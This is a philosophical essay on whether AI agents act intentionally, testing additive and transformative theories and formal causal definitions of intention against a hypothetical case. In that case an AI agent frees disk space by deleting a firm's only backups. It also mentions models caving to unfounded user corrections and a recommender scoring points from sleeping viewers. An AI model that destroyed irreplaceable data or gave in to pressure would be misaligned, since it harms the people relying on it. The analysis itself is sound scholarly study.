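Anscombe observed that we ask why a cat is crouching and slinking along, and answer that it is stalking a bird, even though the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing. An additive theorist would expect this. On this view, the answer gives an end that the crouching serves, as it would for a person, and a person differs in being able to give the answer herself.

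Transformative theorists will point out that we put the question "Why?" to each other and not to the cat. When we ask a person, we want her own reason. So they can agree that the cat has an intention, but only one that differs in species from ours within the same genus, as its perception does. Anscombe's text doesn't settle whether they are right. She denied that the cat's movements express an intention, since she thought that only language or some other convention could do that. But a creature might have the same kind of intention as we do without being able to express it.

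A cat's stalking is largely instinctive, but some animals seem to do more than follow instinct. In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) argues that if animals reason about the means to their ends and devise new means for themselves, they are probably self-conscious. He opposes both neo-Kantians, who think that rationality requires a concept of oneself, and empiricists, who think that animals can be rational without being self-conscious at all. If he is right, the boundary that matters to transformative theorists may not separate human beings from all other animals.

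It is hard to show that an animal has devised something new. In 2002, researchers reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food. Biologists later found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been using a technique that comes naturally to her species.

### Two things called additive

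Philosophers also use "additive" for the view, which Lavin rejects, that an action is a bodily movement plus a mental cause. That view is about what an action consists of, whereas the view Boyle attacks is about how reason relates to the rest of the mind. A person can hold either view without the other.

Davidson gave an additive account of action, which he explained by its mental causes, but not of reason. He thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, and that nobody can have a single belief without many others that fit together fairly rationally. So in his view, a creature could not first have beliefs and later acquire reason.

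Frankfurt held that a movement is an action because the agent guides it, not because of its earlier causes. A spider therefore acts when it walks, but not when a boy moves its legs with strings. Frankfurt also thought that people share simple desires with other animals but differ from them in having further desires about which of these to act on. This seems to add reason to animal desire, though he did not think of an action as a movement with a mental cause added.

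An argument against one of these views may therefore leave the other unaffected. For example, Davidson's problem of deviant causal chains does not show that human desires differ in kind from a cat's, and the Unity Problem does not show that actions lack mental causes.

### Whether the order of means and ends depends on reason

A birdwatcher may crouch in order to see a bird, just as a cat may crouch in order to catch it. A transformative theorist can argue that "in order to" describes a different relation in each case. The birdwatcher crouches because she thinks it will keep her hidden, and this thought makes her crouching a step towards seeing the bird. If she stopped believing it, the crouching would no longer be part of anything she was trying to do. The cat's crouching, like a spider's web, can serve its purpose without the animal having any idea why. So the birdwatcher's steps are connected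 only through her understanding of them, which is close to what Lavin means when he calls the unity of an action self-conscious. If this is right, we can't first find the structure of intentional action in a creature and then ask whether it has reason, because without reason the structure would be different.

One objection to the transformative account is that two things may have the same structure even if they are held together differently. Mortar holds the stones of one arch in place and only their weight holds those of another, but in both arches each stone supports the next. The transformative theorist may reply that the steps of an action no longer hold together as soon as the agent stops seeing their point. But the steps of a cat stalking a bird also depend on how things seem to the cat. It stops crouching when it sees the bird fly away, and it may take another route if a fence is in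 the way.

Another problem is that the birdwatcher may drop to the ground without thinking, and be able to explain why only if someone asks. In that case, she can explain the order in her action, but it is not obvious that her capacity to explain the order also produces it, as the argument requires.

Unlike the cat, the birdwatcher can still conclude that crouching is a poor way to see birds, or give up birdwatching because she is disturbing the nests. She can understand criticism of her aim and of every step she takes. A transformative theorist will say that this affects what each step is, even when nobody criticises anything. On McLear's moderate version, one could say instead that reason affects which steps she takes and when she abandons them, while their order remains of the same kind as the cat's. That seems enough to explain what the birdwatcher does, including how she responds to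 criticism. To show that the order itself is different, the transformative theorist would need to find something about her crouching that this explanation leaves out.

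## What the two accounts say about AI systems

Philosophers developed additive and transformative accounts to explain how human beings differ from other animals, but an AI agent is neither a human being nor an animal. An additive theorist can list the simpler capacities that make up agency and check which of them the agent has. A transformative theorist has to decide whether the agent has reason at all, and her account is compatible with at least three verdicts.

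### Building agency from simpler capacities

Elisabeth Pacherie argues in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. She asks instead what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency. This approach suits AI systems because it doesn't assume that they must resemble people.

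Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar approach and describe seven capacities that systems can have to different degrees. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is.

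| Capacity | What it involves | The agent in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and what one could do | It lists the folders and their sizes, and its instructions describe its tools |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using one's resources to pursue them | It works towards 50 GB of free space, a goal that came from the employee |
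| Expectation | Estimating the value of each available action | Unclear: it may weigh the backups against the logs or just produce the command |
| Decision-making | Selecting an action by its expected value or some other criterion | It deletes the backups and leaves the logs |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Carrying out a sequence of steps over time | It checks the sizes before deleting and the free space afterwards |
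| Learning | Noticing that a result differs from what one expected, and adjusting | It can try another command when one fails, but may retain nothing after the task |
| Autonomy | Exercising the other capacities without outside control | Nobody intervenes between the instruction and the final report |

The agent seems to have most of these capacities to some degree, and several to a much higher degree than the vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of AI agents' goals, and that the agents are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Chai and Railton do not say at what point behaviour becomes intentional action, so an additive theorist has to work that out herself.

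### Where an additive theorist could draw the line

She could draw the line where expectation begins to guide decisions. The vacuum cleaner starts when there is enough dust, and it need not represent that starting will lead to a clean floor. A system that chooses an action because of the result it expects is much closer to Larry, who went to the barber because he believed he would get a haircut there.

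Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes this as the difference between habitual and goal-directed control. Under habitual control, a system has learned that an action is good in a certain situation, but doesn't represent what the action leads to. To tell the two apart in animals, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, separately make the food unattractive to it, and see whether it presses less before it has learned anything new about the lever. A similar test would work on the server. Halfway through the job, the agent could come across a note saying that an engineer has just installed a much larger disk. If it stops to ask whether anyone still needs the space, its deletions probably depended on the value of the result. If it carries on, it may be deleting files out of habit because the task mentioned a full disk.

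Dung himself sets a higher standard for intentional action. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. He calls the last "intentionality", although he doesn't mean the property of being about something. Patrick Butlin had argued that AI systems which choose actions by predicting their outcomes already act for reasons, since they represent facts that count in favour of those actions. Dung thinks representing such facts shows only goal-directed control. A person's brain also represents the movements of her hand in ways she can't experience or reflect on, and we wouldn't call these representations her reasons.

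On Dung's view, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some less demanding way. To count as a belief, a piece of information must be able to combine with different goals and change in response to evidence. The agent on the server may well meet this condition. Once it has found that a folder contains backups, it could delete the folder if its task is to free space, or copy it if its task is to protect the firm's data.

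The agent might also write that speed is a poor reason for deleting backups, then delete the logs instead. If writing this changed what it deleted, an additive theorist who accepts Dung's conditions should conclude that the agent can act for reasons. Dung does not draw this conclusion himself. He does think that a language model without tools lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and only produces text. Tools give it efficacy. Someone still has to start it, but an employee who begins a job when her manager asks is no less an agent for that.

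### Whether the line is arbitrary

Critics can point out that these capacities come in degrees and that we now have two places to draw the line. Dung doesn't think we need a single line, because we learn more from a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses than from the word "agent". Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that we trust agents but only rely on machines, so we need to know which we are dealing with. That is a good reason to want a threshold, but it doesn't show that a sharp one exists, just as the need for a voting age doesn't show that people mature all at once.

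A better answer to the critics is that each line marks a difference in what it takes to change the behaviour. We can stop habitual behaviour only by removing its trigger or retraining the system. We can stop goal-directed behaviour by changing what the system expects to happen. If the system can also reflect on its reasons, we can stop it by persuading it that its reason is a bad one. Experimenters can look for these differences, so the choice between the two lines isn't arbitrary.

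We still have to choose which line the word "intentional" should mark. Most people would say that a cat stalks a bird on purpose, though it can't assess its reasons, and this favours the lower line. The higher line fits better if we want to know whether someone acted for a reason she could defend. An additive theorist can use both, provided she says which she means. There will be borderline cases, but they don't make a distinction arbitrary.

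### Whether the choice was up to the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, its abilities, and its history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Agents also form new goals while pursuing old ones. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may then try the stone on everything else it finds.

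By this standard, a Mars rover is not an agent, because it isn't up to the rover whether or how it explores. Berkich, by contrast, credits two Mars rovers with forming simple intentions because they chose their own routes. The disagreement is partly about how much someone else can decide before the system has nothing left to decide.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examined two systems from 2023. Coscientist was a language model connected to web search, a documentation reader, a code runner and laboratory equipment. It could design and carry out a chemical reaction after a short instruction, but it had a fixed set of tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. The other system was a simulated town whose characters recorded what happened to them, drew conclusions from those records and made daily plans. When one character organised a Valentine's party, others accepted invitations and changed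 their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters count as agents inside the simulation, although the researchers who built the town compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency.

They concluded that language models were not yet agents in the real world, but that a system combining Coscientist's tools with the characters' memory might be one if it could also extend its own tools. This conclusion is now somewhat dated, since Chai and Railton's paper, updated in July 2026, says that most modern AI agents have components for memory and continual adaptation.

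If the agent on the server has no record of earlier jobs, its choice of the backups reflects the kind of system it is, and another run with the same instruction would probably make the same choice. The choice would not be up to this particular agent in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense. However, an individual history seems to matter more for whether a choice expresses someone's character than for whether it is intentional. A man who wakes up with no memory of his life and drinks the glass of water by his bed still drinks it on purpose.

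### If the agent has no standpoint of its own

Boyle and McDowell wrote about people and animals, so we have to work out what their view implies for AI. The most obvious implication is that an AI agent lacks reason and so doesn't act intentionally.

1. A person's steps form an intentional action because she understands how they fit together.
2. To understand this, she needs a unified, self-conscious standpoint, from which she can bring together what she has noticed, make up her mind and answer for her decision.
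3. A language model has no such standpoint.
4. Therefore, even if it goes through the same steps as a person, it is not acting intentionally.

*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse 2026) gives the most detailed support for the third step. It starts from Kant's claim that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. To judge that a food truck is closed, for example, a woman has to take the dark sky, the smell of rain and the closing window together as evidence, commit herself to a claim about the truck, and be ready to withdraw it if the window opens again. A cat that has learned to connect the sound of a tin opener with food has no standpoint from which to ask whether the sound is good evidence. Rousse requires only that people can defend or revise what they think when the question comes up, not that they reflect all the time.

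According to Rousse, current language models are clearly not answerable for their outputs. They often accept a user's correction even when their original answer was right and the user has given no evidence, and training on human ratings encourages this. What a model learns in one conversation is normally lost by the next. Rousse thinks that when a model writes that it was mistaken, it is only producing a suitable reply, not withdrawing a claim it had been committed to. His argument concerns answerability for claims about the world, so concluding that such a system cannot act intentionally requires a further inference.

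Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. People also give in to pressure, and developers could probably train a model to do so less. Forgetting between conversations doesn't show that a model lacks a unified standpoint within one. The language-swapping experiment, in which a model called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in Spanish, is stronger evidence. It suggests that a model's standpoint, if it has one, may not extend to everything the model does, though the swap may have created a split that ordinary runs don't have.

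The last step of the argument has a more serious problem. Transformative theorists can accept that a cat acts intentionally in its own way, even though it lacks reason. So if the agent on the server lacks reason, it follows only that it doesn't act in the way people do. To show that it doesn't act at all, they also have to show that it doesn't act in the way cats do.

### If the agent does have a standpoint

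A transformative theorist could instead conclude that an AI agent has reason and therefore acts. This too is an inference, and Rousse rejects its premise for current language models. But he describes four things a future system would need:

- It would keep track of its commitments, so that it could later defend or withdraw them.
- It would notice when these conflicted with one another or with new evidence.
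- It would care about getting things right, and not only about giving an acceptable reply.
- It would make lasting changes to its commitments when events showed that it was wrong.

An agent can arguably already meet part of this standard during a single task. Its instructions, findings and plan are all in the text it draws on at every step. It might write that a folder contains old logs, then discover a file showing that they are backups, and change its plan. The later finding seems to count against the earlier one, as the open window counts against the claim that the truck is closed.

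If this is enough for reason, the transformative theorist also has to accept that the agent pursues its goals in a different way from a vacuum cleaner, because on her view reason changes what goal pursuit is. The agent's reading of the folder sizes would give it reasons, and its steps would have the same kind of order as a human employee's.

Rousse points out that developers retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once, which breaks up the continuity that we normally assume when we hold someone accountable. If the standpoint belongs to a single run, it disappears when the task ends, though it might last long enough for a ten-minute action. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison helps to explain why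 engineers add external memory to language models, but it is awkward for the view that an agent can't act without lasting memories, since Leonard plainly acts on purpose. Unlike a language model, however, Leonard has a living body and had a life before his injury.

### If the account applies only to living things

Boyle's account is about rational animals, so one could say that it doesn't apply to an AI agent. But that would leave open whether the agent acts, since someone could consistently accept a transformative account of people and an additive account of machines. To conclude that the agent doesn't act, she would need the further premise that only living things can act, or at least that nothing like current AI systems can.

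Barandiaran and Almendros defend a premise of this kind. They say that an agent must meet three conditions. It must produce or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings. It must have norms that arise from this process, so that some things are good or bad for it. And it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, because it builds its own membrane, needs the sugar to keep going, and moves itself. A hospital patient is not acting when a nurse takes care of him, even though the care serves his needs, because the nurse is the source of it.

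In their view, a language model fails the first two conditions. It depends on people and machines to exist, and its training relies on an external measure of error. It partly meets the third, because a model that writes a plan and then follows it is to some extent the source of what it does next. They therefore say that language models carry out operations, which we can interpret as means to an end, but do not perform actions.

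This position doesn't require agents to be able to reason, since it counts bacteria as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a person's norms can come from her habits and identity as well as from biological survival, as when a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right because of the kind of philosopher she wants to be. They require these habits to sustain themselves through her actions.

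An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own server, and stopped running when the money ran out, would have something at stake, at least in a minimal sense. But if it deleted a folder, the deletion would not seem any more intentional than the same deletion by an agent whose bills the firm paid. Self-maintenance seems more relevant to whether anything matters to a system than to whether it does things on purpose. Dung adds that it would be implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. His point counts against excluding all artefacts in principle, but it leaves open whether any existing system is an agent, because none behaves and functions that way.

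### Language first and bodily desire never

Language models acquire their abilities in a different order from children. A child feels hunger and reaches for things long before she can talk, and she learns to give reasons later still. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe the process, developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. To make an agent, they add extended memory, planning methods, ways for the model to check its work, and tools, and sometimes have several models work together. So a model, which never gets hungry or thirsty, may be able to write an argument about whether to delete a file before it has any way of deleting one.

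We could say that even a newly trained model has a goal, since Dung thinks the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex one will do is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. But that goal has little to do with the goals people later give it, such as freeing disk space.

The order of development offers some support to additive theorists, who think that reason and desire are independent capacities and so shouldn't be surprised to find something like reasoning in a system that has no bodily desires. But it is a problem for those of them who explain reason as an ability to monitor and regulate perception and desire, because the model had neither when it learned to produce arguments. In Dreyfus's terms, engineers seem to have skipped the ground floor of the mind and begun with an upper one. An additive theorist can fairly reply that her account is about what the capacities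 are, not about which comes first, but she then has to explain what reasoning is without mentioning the desires it regulates.

An AI agent usually receives its goals in words and pursues them by producing more words, which helps the transformative theorists' case. Language was part of its pursuit of a task from the start, like the chocolate baked into Ward's cupcake, rather than something added later to a simpler, wordless process.

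If reason is a way of having other powers, as Boyle thinks, it can't exist without them. A model that has only learned to predict text has no senses and no tools, yet it may produce quite good arguments. If producing them is reasoning, then reason can exist without other powers. McDowell's version faces the same difficulty, because the model would have acquired a second nature from language without having a first nature.

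Transformative theorists therefore have a strong motive to deny that the model is reasoning, but they need a reason that doesn't depend on their own theory. Rousse provides one when he argues that someone who can write an argument on any subject, but isn't committed to any of its claims, has not judged anything to be true. If he is right that language models are like this, the order in which they acquire abilities is no problem for either account, because they never acquired reason. If models do reason, the order seems to me a bigger problem for the transformative account.

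### Testing for a standpoint

A transformative theorist might say that a human employee acted and an AI agent did not, even if both left exactly the same log. The transformative account can still be tested, because two agents with the same log can have different capacities, which we would discover by changing the circumstances. Rousse's four requirements suggest some ways to do this in the backup case.

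- **Keeping a commitment.** The agent finds that a folder holds the firm's only backups. Many steps later, someone asks it to clear the folder. It should bring up what it found.
- **Resisting pressure.** A user says, without evidence, that the folder is empty. The agent should check before agreeing.
- **Correcting what follows from a mistake.** The agent tells the employee that a folder contains only logs, then discovers that it contains backups. It should correct what it told her as well as change its plan.

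Rousse's requirement that the system care about the truth is harder to test. We could give the agent an incentive to ignore the conflicting evidence, for example by letting it finish its task sooner if it does. If it still investigates, that is some evidence that it is trying to get things right, though training might have rewarded it for investigating.

A transformative theorist might say that an agent could pass all these tests and still not revise its claims *because* they were wrong. Rousse himself thinks this "because" involves more than causes. But we decide whether people have commitments largely by seeing how they defend and revise them. If this is good evidence about people, the transformative theorist needs to explain why it is no evidence about machines. She might answer that we already know people are living creatures who grew up among other speakers, but then she is relying on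 the restriction to living things and needs an argument for it.

These tests could show whether an agent has the standpoint that reason requires, but not whether reason transforms its other capacities. An additive theorist could accept the same results and say that the agent has one more capacity than the vacuum cleaner.

### Both verdicts on the backup case

On the less demanding additive view, the agent deleted the backups intentionally if it chose to delete them because it expected this to free the space. It did not have to write anything first. On the view that follows Dung, it also matters whether the agent could have considered this reason and rejected it. If it compared the backups with the logs and the comparison guided its choice, there is a fairly good case that it acted intentionally even on this view. If it issued the command at once, we would need to know what it would have done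 if someone had questioned its reason. Both verdicts are inferences from these accounts.

A transformative theorist may agree with Rousse that language models have no standpoint, and with Barandiaran and Almendros that they don't meet the conditions for simpler agency either. She will then conclude that nobody deleted the backups intentionally, because the agent merely carried out an operation and the employee didn't know it was doing so. Neither work alone supports this verdict. If she thinks instead that a single run can hold its findings together and correct itself in light of them, she should say that the agent deleted the backups as intentionally as a human colleague would have. If she restricts her account to living things without adding that only living things can act, she has no verdict on the deletion.

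The denial is easier to defend if the agent issued the command without considering anything else than if it noticed that it had mistaken the backups for logs, corrected its earlier message to the employee, and then decided to delete the backups anyway.

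## Formal definitions of intention for AI systems

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to determine whether a system intended a particular result. Older formal models, known as belief-desire-intention frameworks, usually treat intention as an undefined basic notion, so they are little help with a system that learned its behaviour from data. More recent definitions depend on what the system would have chosen if the result had been guaranteed anyway.

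Formal definitions of intention for AI systems cover less than philosophers' accounts do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define only the intention with which an agent acts, such as a critic's aim of finishing her review by Friday. They distinguish this from intentions for the future and from intentional action in general.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Suppose watering them also wets the path. She would still water them if the path were certain to get wet anyway, so wetting it is only a side effect. In general, an agent intends an outcome if some other choice would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did.

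This test needs adjusting when someone has several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. If we guarantee only one, she may still give for the other two. We therefore have to guarantee all three together, but leave out the charity's newsletter, which she will receive but doesn't want. To do this, we look for the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make another choice as good as the one she made.

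### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put this idea into mathematics. They describe the world with variables, such as whether a folder exists, and equations for how each variable depends on others. The agent has a utility function, which gives every complete outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if some set *O′* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

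1. Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*s*, *a*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*s*, *a′*, *O′* as under *a*), taking the maximum over every *a′* in REF(*a*).
2. No smaller set contained in *O′* meets the first condition.

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is one way the world might be, and Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives it. Σ adds up the results for every *s*.
- U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in *s*.
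- *a′* is an alternative action, and REF(*a*), the reference set, contains the alternatives with which we compare *a*.
- "*O′* as under *a*" means that we hold the variables in *O′* at the values *a* would have given them, even though the agent does *a′*.

The left side of the first condition is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the highest expected utility that an alternative would have if the outcomes in *O′* were guaranteed.

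A second step identifies which outcome the agent intends. A surgeon intends to affect whether her patient lives, but she doesn't intend his death, even if he dies. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the agent intends the value *o* of *O* if it intends to affect *O*, thinks *o* is a possible result of its action, and expects no other possible value of *O* to have higher utility.

They also define intending the action itself. The agent must have done it, had at least one alternative, and had no alternative with higher expected utility. They apply this to Davidson's climber by arguing that he had no alternative to letting go once he was unnerved. But the utility condition seems wrong for a woman who drinks a third glass of wine while thinking it the worse choice, since she surely means to drink it. We could say that the wine had the higher utility for her after all, but if we always adjust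 the utilities to fit the choice, they give us no independent evidence of what anyone intended.

### The backup case in numbers

Suppose freeing 50 GB is worth 10 points to the agent on the server. The time needed to delete the logs subtracts 3 points, the time needed to delete the backups subtracts 1, and doing nothing subtracts 0. Whether the firm can restore its data does not change the total. If each deletion is certain to work, we can leave out the probabilities.

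| What we guarantee | Delete backups | Delete logs | Do nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 7 | 0 | |
| The space is freed | 9 | 7 | 10 | Yes, as its end |
| The backup files are removed | 9 | 7 | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The firm cannot restore its data | 9 | 7 | 0 | No, a side effect |

If something else were going to remove the backup files, the agent could do nothing and still get its space, which would be worth 10 points. That is more than the 9 it gets from deleting them, so it intends their removal. If instead the firm's recovery software were broken beyond repair, the firm couldn't restore its data whatever happened. This would free no space, and deleting the backups would still be the best option, so the agent does not intend the loss. Including the loss in a larger set doesn't make it intended either, because any set that includes both the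 loss and the removal contains a smaller one, the removal alone, that already meets the first condition.

Whether the agent intends the removal depends on including "do nothing" in the reference set. If we compare deleting the backups only with deleting the logs, guaranteeing the removal changes nothing, because deleting the logs still scores 7. The agent then intends only to save time, since deleting the logs would also score 9 if it took no longer than deleting the backups. This dependence is not entirely arbitrary, because "Why did you delete the backups?" can mean "rather than leave the disk alone?" or "rather than delete the logs?", and these questions have different answers.

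Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that comparing an action with every alternative can give the wrong answer about what an agent intends. For example, a philanthropist values each school and each clinic he supports at one point, and running either of two programmes subtracts a point. The first programme supports five schools and four clinics, and the second supports two schools and five clinics. He chooses the first, for 8 points against 6. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. If the four clinics were guaranteed, he wouldn't. This comparison therefore implies that he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which is absurd. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the right answer, that he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing with the default action, and sometimes also with what society regards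 as the moral choice, but accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

Calling the firm's loss a side effect doesn't excuse the agent. If it had foreseen the loss and counted it as worse than losing 2 points, the logs would have been the better choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, and they reduce it if the alternative was more burdensome. If the deletion was certain to cause the loss, the agent's blameworthiness is 1, the maximum, because doing nothing would have avoided the loss and taken no time.

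### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward and colleagues object to the step in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick out the best possible value. They imagine a system that recommends videos and scores points when people watch. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the highest score, though the system can't make anyone fall asleep. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, but not when its recommendations keep them watching.

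To avoid this, Ward and colleagues let us guarantee an outcome in some circumstances and not others. On their definition, an agent that follows a policy *π* intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and for each variable in *Y* a set of settings in which we hold it fixed. For every variable in *O*, these settings include *e*.
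2. E(U | *π*) ≤ E(U | *π̂*, *Y* as under *π* in *W*), for some alternative policy *π̂* in the reference set REF(*π*).
3. Neither *Y* nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller and still meet the second condition.

A policy is a rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. A setting is a combination of background facts that the agent doesn't control, such as whether the user is asleep. *W* stands for all the sets of settings in the first condition. E(U | *π*) is the total utility the agent expects from following *π*. On the right, the agent follows *π̂* instead, but within the chosen settings the variables in *Y* keep the values that *π* would have given them. A sleeping user "watches" whatever the system recommends, so guaranteeing that the user watches adds nothing, and the third condition excludes this setting. The backup case involves no uncertainty, so its arithmetic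 stays the same.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if there is a causal path from the agent's decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to the agent's utility. In the backup case, a path leads from the deletion to the firm's loss, but none leads from the loss to the agent's utility. So if we have drawn the paths correctly, the agent did not intend the loss.

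### The problem of closeness

Someone might reply that because these were the only copies, removing them was the same thing as destroying the firm's means of recovery, so the agent can't have intended one without the other. Philosophers call the difficulty here the problem of closeness: how finely may we separate a means from the harm it constitutes?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which whether someone intends to kill depends on the variables in the causal model. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, and his death is what stops the trolley, that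 person intends to kill him.

The backup case works the same way. Suppose we replace "the backup files are removed" and "the firm cannot restore its data" with one variable, "the firm loses its backups". If we guarantee this loss, the space is freed and doing nothing scores 10. The agent now intends the loss, though neither its behaviour nor its utilities have changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable for the hitting and the death is appropriate when someone can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. By this standard, we should separate the removal of the files from the loss of the data if the agent can represent one without the other. It probably could, since there might have been a second copy elsewhere. But the standard has the unwelcome result of treating an agent more leniently if it understands exactly how deleting files leads to the loss of data. A cruder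 agent that can't tell the two apart counts as intending the harm.

The choice of variables can also exclude something an agent plainly wants. A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and she values both. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form the smallest set, and she doesn't count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at the grades. The fix works, but they knew which answer they wanted before they chose the variables, whereas people disagree about the right answer in the backup case.

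### Ashton's legally motivated definitions

Courts already have ways of dealing with people who say they did not aim to cause a harm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on legal practice, mainly in England and the United States, and tries to define intent in terms that could apply to a machine. To have intent under these definitions, a system must be able to choose actions, predict their results with its own causal model, plan, and prefer some states of the world to others. Its intent is judged by what it foresaw when it acted. A result can be intended even if it is unlikely, as when an assassin tries to kill someone by firing from so far away that he will probably miss.

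On Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result by performing an action if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have chosen another action.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. It can foresee that the action may cause the result.
4. Either it aims at or desires the result, or it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause the result.

The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls implicit aim, is very broad. If the agent on the server foresaw that deleting the backups might leave the firm unable to restore its data, it directly intended that outcome, because deleting the logs instead was less likely to cause it. A driver who takes a slightly more dangerous road to save time would directly intend any accident he foresaw as possible. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, and gives the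 example of someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. That is a good reason to treat such conduct as evidence of an aim, but not to treat every avoidable risk as one.

Ashton adds that an agent directly intends any step it must bring about to reach an intended result. This covers removing the backup files only if "must" means required by the plan the agent chose, since deleting the logs would also have freed the space.

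His treatment of side effects is more convincing. Lawyers use the term oblique intent for someone's attitude to a result that she doesn't aim at but knows is practically certain. The standard example is a man who blows up his own aeroplane to collect the insurance and says he had no wish to kill the passengers. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds that on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the owner intends the explosion but not the deaths, and adds a definition to catch the deaths. Suppose an agent intends a result *ô* by doing *a*. It obliquely intends a separate result *o\** if at least one of these holds:

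- P(*o\** | *a*) > *C*
- P(*o\** | *a*, *ô*) > *C*

P is the probability the agent gives to a result if it does *a*, and *C* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The second line covers only cases where the agent gets what it intends. Without it, the owner could avoid meeting the definition by using a bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off.

Suppose *C* is 0.95 and the agent is 97% sure that the firm has no other copies, but expects its delete command to fail half the time. The agent then gives the firm's loss a probability of only 48.5% overall, but 97% if the deletion succeeds. Since 97% is above *C*, it obliquely intends the loss. If it were only 60% sure that there were no other copies, it would not obliquely intend the loss, though it might still be reckless. The definition doesn't include how much the agent values the loss. It also makes closeness less important, because a harm that is nearly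 certain to follow from the means counts as obliquely intended even if we model the harm and the means separately. The man who goes on pumping water he knows to be poisoned would obliquely intend the poisoning.

### Tests on a game-playing program and GPT-4

Applying most of these definitions requires knowing what a system values and believes. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version that doesn't. On this version, a system intends an outcome if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would lead the system to change its policy. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the system would choose the best policy after any change to its surroundings, and abandons a policy only when another is better.

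Ward and colleagues applied their definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. They couldn't check every combination of outcomes, so the first result strictly shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for that program to run to the end.

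Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

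These demonstrations have no success rates, and they apply the definition loosely. The definition requires a change of policy, but GPT-4 may be following the same policy throughout and just responding to a different message. Ward and colleagues recognise that it is unclear how "policy" applies to a language model, and they count any reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the boiler off if something else keeps the room warm.

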